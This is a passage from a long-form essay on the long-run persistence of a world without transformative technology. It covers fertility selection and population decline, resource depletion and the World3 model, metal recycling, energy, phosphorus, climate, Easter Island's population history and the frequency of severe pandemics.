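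Weil reports that the correlation between how many siblings people have and how many children they have is only 0.1 to 0.2. He expects this tendency to raise fertility slightly, but not to replacement in most countries. The low correlation does not obviously conflict with a heritability of 0.3, since children get only half of their genes from each parent. The disagreement is mainly over how much else will change, and data from two generations are not enough to predict what would happen over fifty generations.

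### Why large families might not spread

A second objection is that even a group that goes on having many children will grow only if enough of them keep their parents' habits. The number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share who keep those habits, has to exceed one. Hutterite women in the 1985 research had about 4.5 daughters each, so the group could have lost three-quarters of every generation without shrinking, whereas a group with 1.3 daughters per woman would shrink if it lost a quarter.

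Some daughters from large families have small families themselves, and daughters who move the other way may not make up the loss. Suppose women with large families have 1.3 daughters each, of whom 70% go on to have large families. Other women have 0.6 daughters each, of whom 10% do so. A daughter from a large family is then seven times as likely to have a large family as a daughter from a small one, which looks like strong inheritance. Yet eventually only about half of women have large families, and the population shrinks by 3.5% every generation. A correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes is therefore not enough to show that a population will grow.

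Birth rates can also fall in groups that have large families. In the United States, religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s both had families about a fifth smaller than their counterparts born in the 1940s. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas, write that fertility is low or falling "among secular and religious populations" (quoted on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026). If even the most fertile groups end up below replacement, selection among groups would slow population decline but not end it.

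These objections are strong for the next century or two but weaker for the next ten thousand years, because the share of children who leave a group can change. Some communities keep more of their children than others and would grow faster as a result, so selection would favour whatever makes people stay. Low birth rates would end if even one group combined high fertility with low losses for long enough.

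The better reply to Bostrom is that conditions would keep changing, because people can invent new ways to live even if they stop inventing machines. Collins and Page discuss a model by other researchers in which new lifestyles keep appearing, each attracting people away from large families, so fertility stays low indefinitely. They answer that each new lifestyle would have to differ from the ones the growing part of the population had already learned to resist. People in rich countries already have almost complete control over births, and hardly any of their children die, so large gains in birth control and child survival cannot happen there again.

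Better contraception, lower child mortality and rising incomes all came with technical progress. A world without much progress would have fewer such shocks to birth rates, so selection for higher fertility should have a better chance of raising them than it did in the 20th century. Bostrom is probably right that birth rates would eventually rise, if such a world survives long enough and nobody deliberately limits births. But the population might shrink a great deal first.

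### How far the population could fall

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection, summarised in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, has the population reaching 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. World fertility was 2.3 children per woman in 2024, and more than half of all countries were below 2.1. By 2026, 64 countries and territories had passed their peak population, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*.

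The decline may arrive sooner. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate, which they put at about 2.2 children per woman because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. One reason is that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also found that the local trend in fertility was downward in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and had levelled off in none of those 219.

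If fertility stayed at 1.5 children per woman, a population of 10 billion would shrink to 10 million in a little over 600 years, assuming 30 years per generation. Replacement is 2.1 children per woman, so each generation would be 1.5/2.1, or 71%, as large as the one before. The number of generations needed for a thousandfold decline is ln 1,000/ln 1.4, which is between 20 and 21.

| Children per woman | Years from 10 billion people to 10 million | Years from 10 billion people to 10,000 |
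|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 370 | 740 |
| 1.5 | 620 | 1,230 |
| 1.8 | 1,340 | 2,690 |
| 2.0 | 4,250 | 8,500 |

Population decline starts more slowly in projections that track people by age, because fertility takes time to fall everywhere and people live longer. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) assumes that life expectancy rises to 100. If world fertility settles at 1.5 children per woman, the projected population falls below 1 billion around 2400. If it settles at 1.2, the average in East Asia, this happens in 2340, and the population halves again in the next 40 years. In such futures, only about 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with the 120 billion born so far.

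*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) gives a bleaker forecast, in which fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman and the population falls from 1 billion in 2300 to 10 million in 2500. At that fertility, with 30-year generations, a hundredfold fall would take about 310 years rather than the forecast's 200. The paper is right that the population would keep falling, but its date for near-extinction, the year 3000, is too early by at least a century or two.

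Spears and Geruso made the same point in their book *After the Spike* (2025). If fertility were 1.6 children per woman worldwide, the population would peak at about 10.2 billion in 2080. It would then keep falling, rather than drop to 6, 4 or 2 billion "and hold there" (quoted from the book by the blog The Dangerous Economist, 2025). They also warn that a long period of very low birth rates could bring human extinction closer. In an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper* (2023), they wrote that a small population might not survive a threat that a larger one could withstand.

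Low birth rates would probably not cause extinction by themselves. Ten million people would still be more than Bostrom's estimate of about 4 million in the age of hunter-gatherers. For the population to fall from there to a few thousand, people everywhere, including any remaining Hutterites or Amish, would have to stay below replacement for several more centuries. A single group that stayed above replacement would reverse the decline. In the second row of the table on departures, a group starts as one person in a thousand and loses 36% of each generation through members leaving, yet the world population still begins growing again after 460 years.

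The greater danger is to industrial civilisation, since 10 million people might be too few to sustain every specialised trade. The date at which fertility recovers therefore matters. According to Spears and colleagues, the population would settle at about 8 billion if fertility started to return to replacement in 2125, but at between 2 and 4 billion if the return began in 2175.

### What could keep births at replacement

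A population stays stable only if its average fertility is very close to replacement, because small differences compound over generations. Over 10,000 years, or about 333 generations, 10 billion people would dwindle to fewer than 1,000 at 2.0 children per woman and grow to about 25 trillion at 2.15. For the population to end within a factor of ten of its starting size, long-run average fertility would have to be between about 2.085 and 2.115.

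World population has been nearly stable before. It grew from an estimated 231 million in the year 1 to 438 million in 1500, which Weil calculates as 0.04% a year. Nobody aimed for this result; Malthusian checks lowered growth when the population was large and raised it when the population was small. A stable population needs a correcting force of this kind, not a birth rate that happens to be exactly right.

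Prices no longer push birth rates back up when a population shrinks. Weil points out that land and other natural resources have little effect on incomes in rich countries, so a smaller population doesn't make each person much richer. Even if it did, richer people no longer have more children. Shrinking doesn't make people much poorer either. Weil calculates that a country whose population falls by 2% a year has consumption per person only 7.5% below that of a country with a stable population, or 14.5% below if he allows for the greater needs of the old. Cheaper housing might help young couples, but Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick note that housing prices affect owners and renters in opposite ways. They conclude that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1 children per woman.

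Governments could try to raise birth rates by spending more on children. Weil uses estimates by the demographer Lyman Stone to calculate that raising American fertility from its 2020 level of 1.71 to replacement would take about $5,300 more a year for every child. The total would be $387 billion a year, or half of the defence budget. That is affordable, but the estimate extrapolates from much smaller programmes. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that payments and other support can change annual fertility rates a good deal without changing how many children women have over their lives, because many couples have the same children earlier. They also find that lifetime fertility has not recovered where it has fallen low. Singapore committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility fell to 0.87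 in 2025.

Voters may also be unwilling to pay for higher birth rates. Children cost money for two decades before they work. Weil compares the UN's central projection for South Korea with an immediate return to replacement fertility in 2024, and finds that this would lower consumption per person until the early 2050s, by as much as 8.9% in 2043. A selfish voter with 30 years to live would be worse off, and most voters in an ageing country are in roughly that position. Weil does not rule the policy out, because people make large sacrifices in wartime and less democratic governments may find it easier to plan far ahead. Marois and Lutz of the research institute IIASA would rather have no fertility target, and recommend adapting pensions and labour markets to low fertility and investing in education. That is sensible advice for this century, but it would not stabilise a population over a thousand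 years.

Norms are even harder to rely on. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* attributes the decline mostly to a change in adults' priorities, with parenthood mattering less than it did. Those priorities could change back, but no known force would make fertility settle at two children per woman. Even among American women born in 1960, who averaged two children, Weil reports that only 35% had exactly two. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to hold near 1 in East Asia and 1.5 in northern Europe, and think that only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8.

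Demographers used to assume that fertility would return to replacement level. In 1992 the UN projected that Japan's would rise from 1.5 births per woman to 2.1 by 2050. It later assumed that low-fertility countries would settle at 1.85 in the long run, which proved little more accurate, and in 2012 it stopped using a fixed level. In its 2022 revision, it gave Japan, South Korea and China each less than a 10% chance of being at or above replacement level in 2100.

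Selection could bring fertility back to the replacement level of 2.1 but would not hold it there. Weil observes that if high-fertility groups took over, average fertility would be rising faster and faster as it passed that level. Unless governments intervened, the population would then grow until crowding raised deaths or lowered births, as in Bostrom's scenario. A policy that worked over thousands of years would therefore have to encourage births in some periods and discourage them in others. In the second half of the 20th century, writers such as Garrett Hardin argued that only the community could be trusted to decide how many children people had, but a government with that power might well abuse it.

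### Whether a return to subsistence would be a catastrophe

If births do rise again and nobody limits them, people end up back at subsistence income. How bad that would be depends on whether more deaths or fewer births stop the population growing. In a population of constant size, the yearly birth rate is one divided by life expectancy, so a life expectancy of 80 means 12.5 births per thousand people. If customs kept the birth rate at 30 per thousand, the population could stop growing only when life expectancy had fallen to about 33. If people instead married later or had fewer children as housing and food became more expensive, they could stay healthy and live at a subsistence income well above what they need to survive.

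The first outcome would be terrible for the people in it, most of whom would die decades earlier than people do now. If no famine or epidemic killed a tenth of humanity at once, it would not count as a global catastrophe by the usual definitions, which require a large loss of life in a short time. The species would survive, and states, cities and writing could too, as they did in most farming societies.

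Whether a return to subsistence would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense depends on whether it would be permanent. It need not be, since England escaped from subsistence. It would be permanent in a world that never developed transformative technology, but then the lost potential would come from the missing technology, and a world that stayed comfortable without that technology would lose it too.

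A gradual return to subsistence is therefore best described as a poorer form of persistence. A sudden return could itself be a catastrophe, as in the model where farmers run out of surplus food and death rates are high for a short period. Even a gradual return would make other disasters more dangerous. People with no surplus have little to spend on grain reserves, vaccines or the search for asteroids, and a bad harvest that would do little harm in a rich country could kill many of them.

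## Whether present technology could be kept supplied

Even with stable birth rates, a world would not stay comfortable if it ran out of the materials its technology uses. Industrial society depends largely on materials that took millions of years to form, such as coal, oil, metal ores and phosphate rock. According to the depletion view, people mine the best deposits first, and better technology has so far made up for the declining quality of the rest. On this view, if innovation stopped, output would fall to pre-industrial levels over a century or two, even without war or plague.

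Forecasts of when a material will run out often confuse reserves with resources. Reserves are the deposits that companies have measured and could mine at a profit today. Resources also include poorer, deeper and undiscovered deposits, and are usually several times larger. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore doesn't give the date when a material will run out.

### How growth leads to overshoot

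The best-known version of the depletion view is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term problems. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the book concluded that if people kept pursuing growth regardless of environmental damage, food, living standards and finally population would fall sharply during the 21st century.

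The team used a computer model called World3, which links population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Population and industry each grow through a feedback loop. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more goods to invest in further factories. As the best resource deposits run out, industry spends more of its capital on extracting the rest, which leaves less for replacing machines and investing in farms. Industrial output falls, followed by food production. The population keeps rising for a while because the next generation of parents has already been born, and then deaths increase. These delays cause the model to overshoot instead of levelling off.

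Finding more resources adds little time if use keeps growing. If a stock would last *R* years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the stock lasts ln(1 + *gR*)/*g* years. With 3% growth, a 250-year stock lasts 71 years and a 500-year stock lasts 92. In the World3 model, doubling the initial resources lets industry grow until pollution, rather than resource depletion, causes the collapse. Very strong technological progress postpones the decline to the end of the century. Only the model's "stabilized world" scenario, in which population and industrial output stop growing, avoids overshoot.

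### What the tests of World3 show

Several researchers have compared World3's scenarios with data from after 1972. Graham Turner found in 2008 and 2012 that the data best matched the standard run, which ends in collapse through resource depletion. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Herrington found a closer match with the scenarios that assume doubled resources or very strong technology.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and changed the model to fit the data. They let a program vary 35 of its parameters, such as how long machines last, and kept the values that best reproduced eight sets of figures from recent decades. The average error fell by 18%. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses because of resource depletion, with the decline starting between 2024 and 2030.

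This is weaker evidence of a coming collapse than it may seem, because scenarios with very different futures fit past data about equally well. Before recalibration, the average error was 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for the run with doubled resources. Nebel and colleagues also had no direct measure of the remaining stock of resources. They used the yearly change in fossil fuel consumption, which doesn't show how much fuel is left. The recalibration made the fit for resources slightly worse, although resources drive the predicted collapse. It also produced an impossible value, with 102% of working-age people in the labour force.

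Nebel and colleagues consider World3 valid only up to the peak, because it keeps the relationships between its variables constant, while real people would reorganise their economies during a crisis. They also note that an index of human development began to fall in 2019 and that the world's death rate rose in 2020, but the Covid-19 pandemic explains much of both changes.

A later test, Warm's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), appeared as a guest blog post. It uses motor vehicle production to represent industrial output, according to *Limits to Growth Update*, and finds that physical output is growing more slowly and that production per person is levelling off. Both would also happen in a world approaching a plateau without collapsing.

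World3 is good evidence that a growing economy can overshoot if it responds late to shortages. It is less informative about a world without transformative technology, which might have little growth. But using a nonrenewable resource at a steady rate would still eventually exhaust it.

### Whether used materials can be recovered

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought that even an economy with no growth would run down. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) and later work, he argued that matter disperses as people use it. Tyres wear into dust, coins lose metal as people handle them, and rain washes fertiliser into the sea. He eventually proposed a "fourth law" of thermodynamics, under which a system that receives energy but no new matter cannot keep doing work at a constant rate forever.

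Physicists have not accepted this law. Energy can concentrate dispersed atoms again, and sunlight constantly supplies the Earth with energy. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres replied that lost material also accumulates in places such as landfills, until people can recover as much from the waste each year as they add to it.

The main practical problem is the cost of recovery. A tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore if the ore is 0.5% copper, and about 20,000 tonnes of ordinary rock at 0.005%. The theoretical minimum energy for separating the copper less than doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the concentration, but miners have to move and crush a hundred times as much rock. Recovery is possible, contrary to what Georgescu-Roegen claimed, but a society could become much poorer while attempting it, as he argued.

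*Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy* (Charpentier Poncelet, Helbig and colleagues, 2022) estimates how quickly the economy loses 61 metals. Its model traces a year's worth of newly extracted metal through production, use and recycling until all of it has ended up in waste, in the environment or as an impurity in another material. The model assumes that technology doesn't change, which makes it unusually suitable for studying a world without transformative technology.

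Iron and the metals mainly alloyed with it stay in use for 150 years on average, precious metals for 61 years, and other widely used metals, such as copper and aluminium, for 50 years. Specialty metals, which include many used in electronics and batteries, stay in use for 12 years. After 500 years, about 5% of the iron and 10% of the gold would still be in use. For 43 of the 61 metals, most of the loss occurs when people throw products away without recovering the metal, or when recycling fails to separate it.

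These lifetimes show how much mining a world without growth would need, since the amount in use equals yearly extraction multiplied by the average lifetime. Ten billion people with 10 tonnes of iron each, roughly the level in rich countries, would need about 670 million tonnes of new iron a year, less than half of the 1.7 billion tonnes miners now extract. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, so people would face rising costs long before they ran out.

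Copper is a harder case. The US Geological Survey estimates reserves at about 1 billion tonnes and the total resource, including undiscovered deposits, at about 5.6 billion. Suppose the world keeps 1 billion tonnes in use, or 100 kg for each of 10 billion people, and products last 30 years. If recyclers recover 90% of the copper each time, mines have to replace the 100 million tonnes lost every 30 years.

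| Recovered per 30-year cycle | New copper needed per year | Reserves last | Total resource lasts | Stock left after 1,000 years without mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 million tonnes | 300 years | 1,700 years | 3% |
| 99% | 0.33 million tonnes | 3,000 years | 17,000 years | 72% |

Today's practice is much worse than either row of the table. If copper stayed in use for 50 years, the average for widely used non-ferrous metals, the same stock would need 20 million tonnes of new copper a year, and the total resource would last 280 years. Charpentier Poncelet and colleagues report that collection and sorting seldom recover 90% of a metal, and remelting loses more. Exceptions include jewellery and the platinum equipment used in glassmaking, which owners look after because they are valuable. If copper became scarce, its price would give people a similar reason to recover it. Longer-lasting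 products would help as much as better recycling, since doubling their lifetime from 30 years to 60 would double every duration in the table that assumes mining.

Specialty metals would run short first at present rates of loss, though some of these losses could be reduced. Over 95% of gallium and germanium is lost during production, largely because miners want another metal in the same ore and discard the rest. Companies could recover more of both, but this would take more energy.

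### Energy without fossil fuels

Fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and they can't be recycled once burned. BP's Statistical Review estimated that proved reserves would last roughly 50 years for oil, 50 for gas and 140 for coal at 2020 rates of use. The total resource is larger, especially for coal, but it would not supply an industrial world for thousands of years on any plausible estimate. To sustain a lasting plateau, people would have to replace fossil fuels using technology that already exists.

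Sunlight could supply more energy than the world uses, which is an average of about 20 trillion watts. If solar farms yield 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, they could meet this demand by covering 2 million square kilometres, about 1.3% of the world's land. Most solar panels use silicon, glass and aluminium, which are abundant, and smaller amounts of copper and silver. Panels last about 25 to 30 years and usually generate as much energy as it took to make them within two years, so replacing old panels would take less than a tenth of their output.

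The difficult part is using electricity for everything that fuels do now. Wind and solar power produced only about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is a minority of energy use. Pumped water and batteries can store power for hours or days, but storing it from summer to winter is expensive. Electric furnaces can melt scrap steel, and Brazilian companies make some new iron with charcoal. Nitrogen fertiliser made from ammonia helps to feed nearly half of humanity, and Norwegian factories were already making ammonia for it from water, air and hydroelectric power in the 1920s. Long-distance flight would probably become much more expensive.

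Nuclear power could help, but ordinary reactors depend on uranium, which is also limited. Known resources of about 8 million tonnes would last more than a century at present use, but little more than a decade if these reactors supplied all of today's electricity. Breeder reactors can get about 60 times as much energy from each tonne by turning the most common form of uranium into fuel. Russia has run commercial-scale breeders since 1980, so they would not require a new invention, but they have cost more than ordinary reactors and make it easier to obtain material for weapons.

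### Phosphorus and soil

Energy has many possible sources, but nothing can replace phosphorus, which every living cell needs. The US Geological Survey estimates phosphate rock reserves at about 74 billion tonnes and total resources at over 300 billion. Mines produce about 240 million tonnes a year. At that rate, reserves would last about 300 years and total resources about 1,250. About two-thirds of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so a war or blockade could cause shortages much sooner.

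Dana Cordell and colleagues estimated in 2009 that only about a fifth of the phosphorus mined for food production reaches the food people eat. The rest stays in soil, washes into rivers or ends up in manure and crop waste. Farmers in China and Japan returned human waste to their fields for centuries, and some sewage works now extract phosphorus as a mineral. If such methods reduced mining by 90%, the known resource would last about 12,500 years.

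Soil renews itself, but slowly. In 2007 the geologist David Montgomery compiled measurements from around the world and found that ploughed fields typically lose soil 10 to 100 times faster than it forms. A field that loses a millimetre more than it gains each year loses 30 cm in 300 years. He also found that erosion is much closer to the rate of soil formation where farmers plant without ploughing. Terraces and permanent plant cover have similar effects, and farmers have grown rice on some Asian terraces for many centuries. Soil could therefore last for thousands of years, but only if farmers everywhere adopted these practices, which many do not use now.

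### Why past forecasts of scarcity failed

Economists have a strong reply to the depletion view. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less, recycle it or switch to something else. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, yet reserves are now over three times as large. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper, after inflation, over the next decade. All five did, though Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other decades.

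Some of this record did not depend on innovation. Companies explored more land, higher prices made poorer ores profitable, and manufacturers replaced copper with aluminium in power lines. A world without transformative technology could keep doing all of this, and it would also keep every mining technique invented so far.

A world limited to present technology would lack the kind of new extraction methods that have offset the depletion of oil and copper in the past. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil output in most of the United States would peak by about 1970. It did, and then declined for decades, even though prices rose steeply in the 1970s. Total US output passed its 1970 level only in 2018, after companies had learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing. Copper miners now work much poorer ores than they did in 1900, but better machines and chemistry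 have kept costs from rising to match.

So prices would still prevent sudden exhaustion, but costs would probably rise. Living standards would hold only if environmental damage also stopped, because better technology could no longer offset it.

### Climate change

Climate change would add to these costs for a very long time. Under current policies, warming would reach about 2.8°C by 2100, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, concludes that warming has already slowed the growth of farm productivity and further warming will increase the risks to food and water. Temperatures would roughly stop rising once net carbon dioxide emissions reached zero, but they would stay high for centuries.

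Sea level would respond even more slowly. Over the next 2,000 years, the IPCC expects a rise of about 2 to 6 metres if warming peaks at 2°C, and 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5°C. Even the lower range would force people to move or defend many of today's ports. But the lower range averages only 1 to 3 mm a year, and people rebuild most structures many times in 2,000 years. The IPCC's findings imply large losses, especially for poor farmers in hot countries, but do not suggest that industry would become impossible at 3°C.

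The harm would be greatest if people kept burning coal until it ran short, because they would then have to build replacements while dealing with the damage.

### The test case of Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is the standard example of a society that ruined itself by using up its resources. When the Dutch arrived in 1722, they found about 3,000 people, hundreds of huge statues and almost no trees. Palm forest had once covered much of the island. In the popular account, about 15,000 people cut down the forest and then starved, fought and resorted to cannibalism in the 1600s, which left only 10 to 20% of them alive.

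Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, showed how this could happen. They combined Malthusian population growth with a renewable resource, the island's forest and soil, which anyone could use freely. If *S* is the resource and *L* the population, then

change in *S* per decade = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) − *hLS*,

change in *L* per decade = *L*(*fhS* − *m*).

The resource regrows at a rate set by *r*, up to a maximum *K*, while each person harvests *hS*, where *S* is the remaining stock. Each unit harvested per person raises the population growth rate by *f*, and without any harvest the population would shrink at rate *m*. Brander and Taylor set *K* at 12,000, *r* at 0.04, *h* at 0.000004, *f* at 4 and *m* at 0.1. With these values, forty settlers arriving around the year 400 become about 10,000 people some 900 years later. The resource keeps shrinking for another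 250 years, and the population falls to 3,800 by 1722.

The slow growth of the palms causes the crash. The island's species takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, compared with seven to ten for the common palms elsewhere in Polynesia. When *r* is set to 0.35 to represent the faster palms, the population rises to a steady level with hardly any overshoot. Even with slow palms, the population eventually settles at about 4,800 instead of dying out. Taylor's later version of the model, in *Environmental crises*, adds a tipping point beyond which both the resource and the people disappear. In that version, rules against overharvesting keep the society further from that point.

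The model's dates no longer fit, because archaeologists now think settlers arrived around 1250. If the same simulation started then, the population would peak around 2150. In 1722 it would be about 2,500 and still rising, with about nine-tenths of the forest and soil intact. The Dutch found close to that many people, but the forest had gone. Overharvesting by a growing population therefore cannot be the whole explanation. *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats* (2025) concludes that rats, which arrived with the settlers, ate the palm seeds and prevented the forest from regrowing as people cleared it.

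Genetic evidence also counts against a crash. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who probably lived before Peruvian slave raids in the 1860s. A severe crash reduces genetic diversity among survivors and their descendants. The researchers compared the genomes with simulations of many possible population histories. The best match was a small founding population that grew steadily. Histories in which the population fell by half or more in the 1600s did not fit. A smaller decline could have escaped detection, and the genomes cannot show how much environmental damage there was.

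The archaeological evidence from the same year is less reliable. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) used satellite images to map gardens where islanders had spread stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. It found only 0.76 square kilometres of them, compared with earlier estimates of roughly 4 to 21, and calculated that they could have fed at most 3,901 people. However, 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the calculation uses 760. The correct maximum appears to be about 390 people, so either most food came from elsewhere or the survey missed many gardens. Critics quoted in Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* make both objections. The study still suggests that rock gardens could not have supported 15,000 people, but it is poor evidence for any particular population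 size.

Some researchers still see signs of decline before 1722. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, link population declines to climate and the loss of the palms. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* finds no collapse in the radiocarbon dates, and the genetic results make a catastrophic crash unlikely. The islanders lost nearly all their trees but continued to feed themselves from stone gardens and the sea. Slave raiders and smallpox then reduced them to about 110 people in the 19th century.

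Easter Island is therefore no longer good evidence that using up a resource destroys a society. But it is only modest evidence that an industrial society would cope, because its few thousand farmers needed far less than a world that has to make fertiliser and solar panels.

### What could last, and at what standard of living

A world with a steady population could probably use known methods to produce electricity, iron, aluminium and nitrogen fertiliser for as long as it could maintain the factories. Soil and phosphorus could last for thousands of years if farmers prevented erosion and reused waste, and so could copper if recycling rose well above today's level. Oil, gas and coal would run out sooner, as would uranium used in ordinary reactors. Many specialty metals would become too scarce for disposable products. Helium, which hospitals use to cool scanners, escapes into space once released.

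Higher costs would not by themselves return people to pre-industrial poverty. Suppose a country spends 10% of its income on energy and raw materials. If their cost doubles, buying the same amount takes about another 10% of its income, and if the cost rises fivefold, about another 40%. World income per person has grown more than tenfold since 1820, so even the larger loss would leave most of that gain. ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report* describes a research review that found everyone could have a decent standard of living with a fraction of the materials and energy the world now uses.

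Supplying 8 to 10 billion people in this way for a few centuries seems feasible. Over thousands of years the margin for error is much smaller, because each generation would have to maintain the soil and recover its metals even when it was cheaper not to. A population of 1 or 2 billion would find this easier, if it still had enough specialists and birth rates stayed low.

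## Pandemics, natural and deliberate

A world that kept itself fed and supplied for thousands of years would have many epidemics. How long it lasted would depend on how often the worst ones came and whether any could kill enough people to end civilisation or the species.

### The worst epidemics on record

The Black Death is the deadliest known epidemic. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists it as killing about 138 million people, or 35% of everyone alive. That death toll is the midpoint between common estimates of 75 million and 200 million, which differ so much partly because historians have far better records for Europe than for Asia.

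The epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas after 1492 killed a larger share of the people they reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Alexander Koch and colleagues that 90% of the indigenous population died, which on their figures was about 55 million people over a century. Nobody counted the population beforehand, and estimates of its size run from under 10 million to over 100 million. War, forced labour and hunger also killed people, so the share of deaths due to disease is uncertain too.

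| Epidemic | Period | Estimated deaths | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonine plague | 165–180 | 7.5 million | 3.7% |
| Black Death | 1330s–1350s | 75–200 million | 19–50% |
| Epidemics in the Americas | about 1492–1600 | about 55 million | about 13% |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1–5% |
| Covid-19, first two years | 2020–2021 | 15 million | 0.2% |

The Plague of Justinian in the 6th century may also have killed more than a tenth of humanity, but some historians think its toll was far lower. That makes two or three epidemics of this size in about 1,500 years, all before modern medicine.

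### How many to expect in a thousand years

Marani, Katul and colleagues estimated how often severe epidemics occur in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls. For each of those 182, they calculated an intensity, the share of the world's population that died per year of the epidemic. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs have cut short many epidemics since then.

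For all but the milder epidemics, the chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity *i* is roughly proportional to i^(−0.71), so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, unlike the thin tail of human height, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, so Marani and colleagues combined their curve with the number recorded in each 20-year period. The 1918 influenza killed about 0.57% of humanity a year. Since 1600, the yearly probability of an epidemic at least that intense has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%. It is now near the bottom of that range, which corresponds to one such epidemic every 879 years. An epidemic as intense as Covid-19 would come once in 129 years. A 2023 correction replaced the original paper's figures of 400 and 59 years, which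 people still quote.

A newer estimate is higher. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, with influenza and coronaviruses spreading through a model of today's travel, health care and government responses. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2 to 3%. A pandemic that comes once in a thousand years would kill about 220 million people, or 2.8% of humanity.

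| Pandemic at least this severe | Marani and colleagues, number per 1,000 years | Madhav and colleagues, number per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 8 | 20–30 |
| 100 million deaths today | not estimated | 6 |
| 1918 influenza, as a share of population | 1 | about 4 |
| 220 million deaths today | not estimated | 1 |

(The 1918 row uses a toll of 32 million, about 1.7% of the people then alive.)

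The two studies disagree by even more than the table suggests. Marani and colleagues used reported Covid-19 deaths. If they had used the 15 million in the first table, their curve would give a pandemic that deadly only once in about 270 years. Three pandemics since 1900 have killed at least that many people: the 1918 influenza, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19. That is a rate of 24 per thousand years, which fits the simulations better, though three events are too few to show which study is right. Madhav and colleagues also consider their figures a lower bound, because they left out bacteria, diseases that insects carry, unknown pathogens and any pathogens that people release.

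### Why nobody can extrapolate to the worst case

If the curve from 1600 to 1945 continued beyond the worst epidemics on record, an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity within a year would come about once in 6,800 years, and one that killed everyone within a year about once in 35,000. Before the correction, Marani and colleagues made a similar calculation in a conference abstract and found that a pandemic would kill most of humanity at least once in 12,000 years on average. The correction would lengthen this to roughly 26,000 years.

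Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. Extrapolating the curve gives about six epidemics that would kill everyone in that time, although most diseases would have spread less easily among foragers. The curve is based on epidemics that killed at most a few per cent of humanity, and it does not account for anything that might stop a much larger one.

Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC and concluded that the death tolls are "extremely fat-tailed". In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually thins out, fits them equally well. Under his heavy-tailed fit, 1.9% of epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths would kill more than 800 million people, compared with 0.3% under his log-normal fit. For a toll above 8 billion, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 24. The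 data also have large gaps. The Black Death is the only epidemic they include between 735 and 1485.

The forum essay *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* obtained even more varied results from one type of curve. Its author fitted heavy-tailed curves to the share of humanity that epidemics killed in each year since 1500. The yearly chance of extinction was 0.08% with one choice of how many bad years to include, but about 1 in 10³⁴ with only the two worst years, 1519 and 1520. The author had multiplied the recorded deaths for those two years by about 16 to allow for missing records, using a correction borrowed from research on wars. In reply to a commenter, the author guessed that the true chance for a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion a year.

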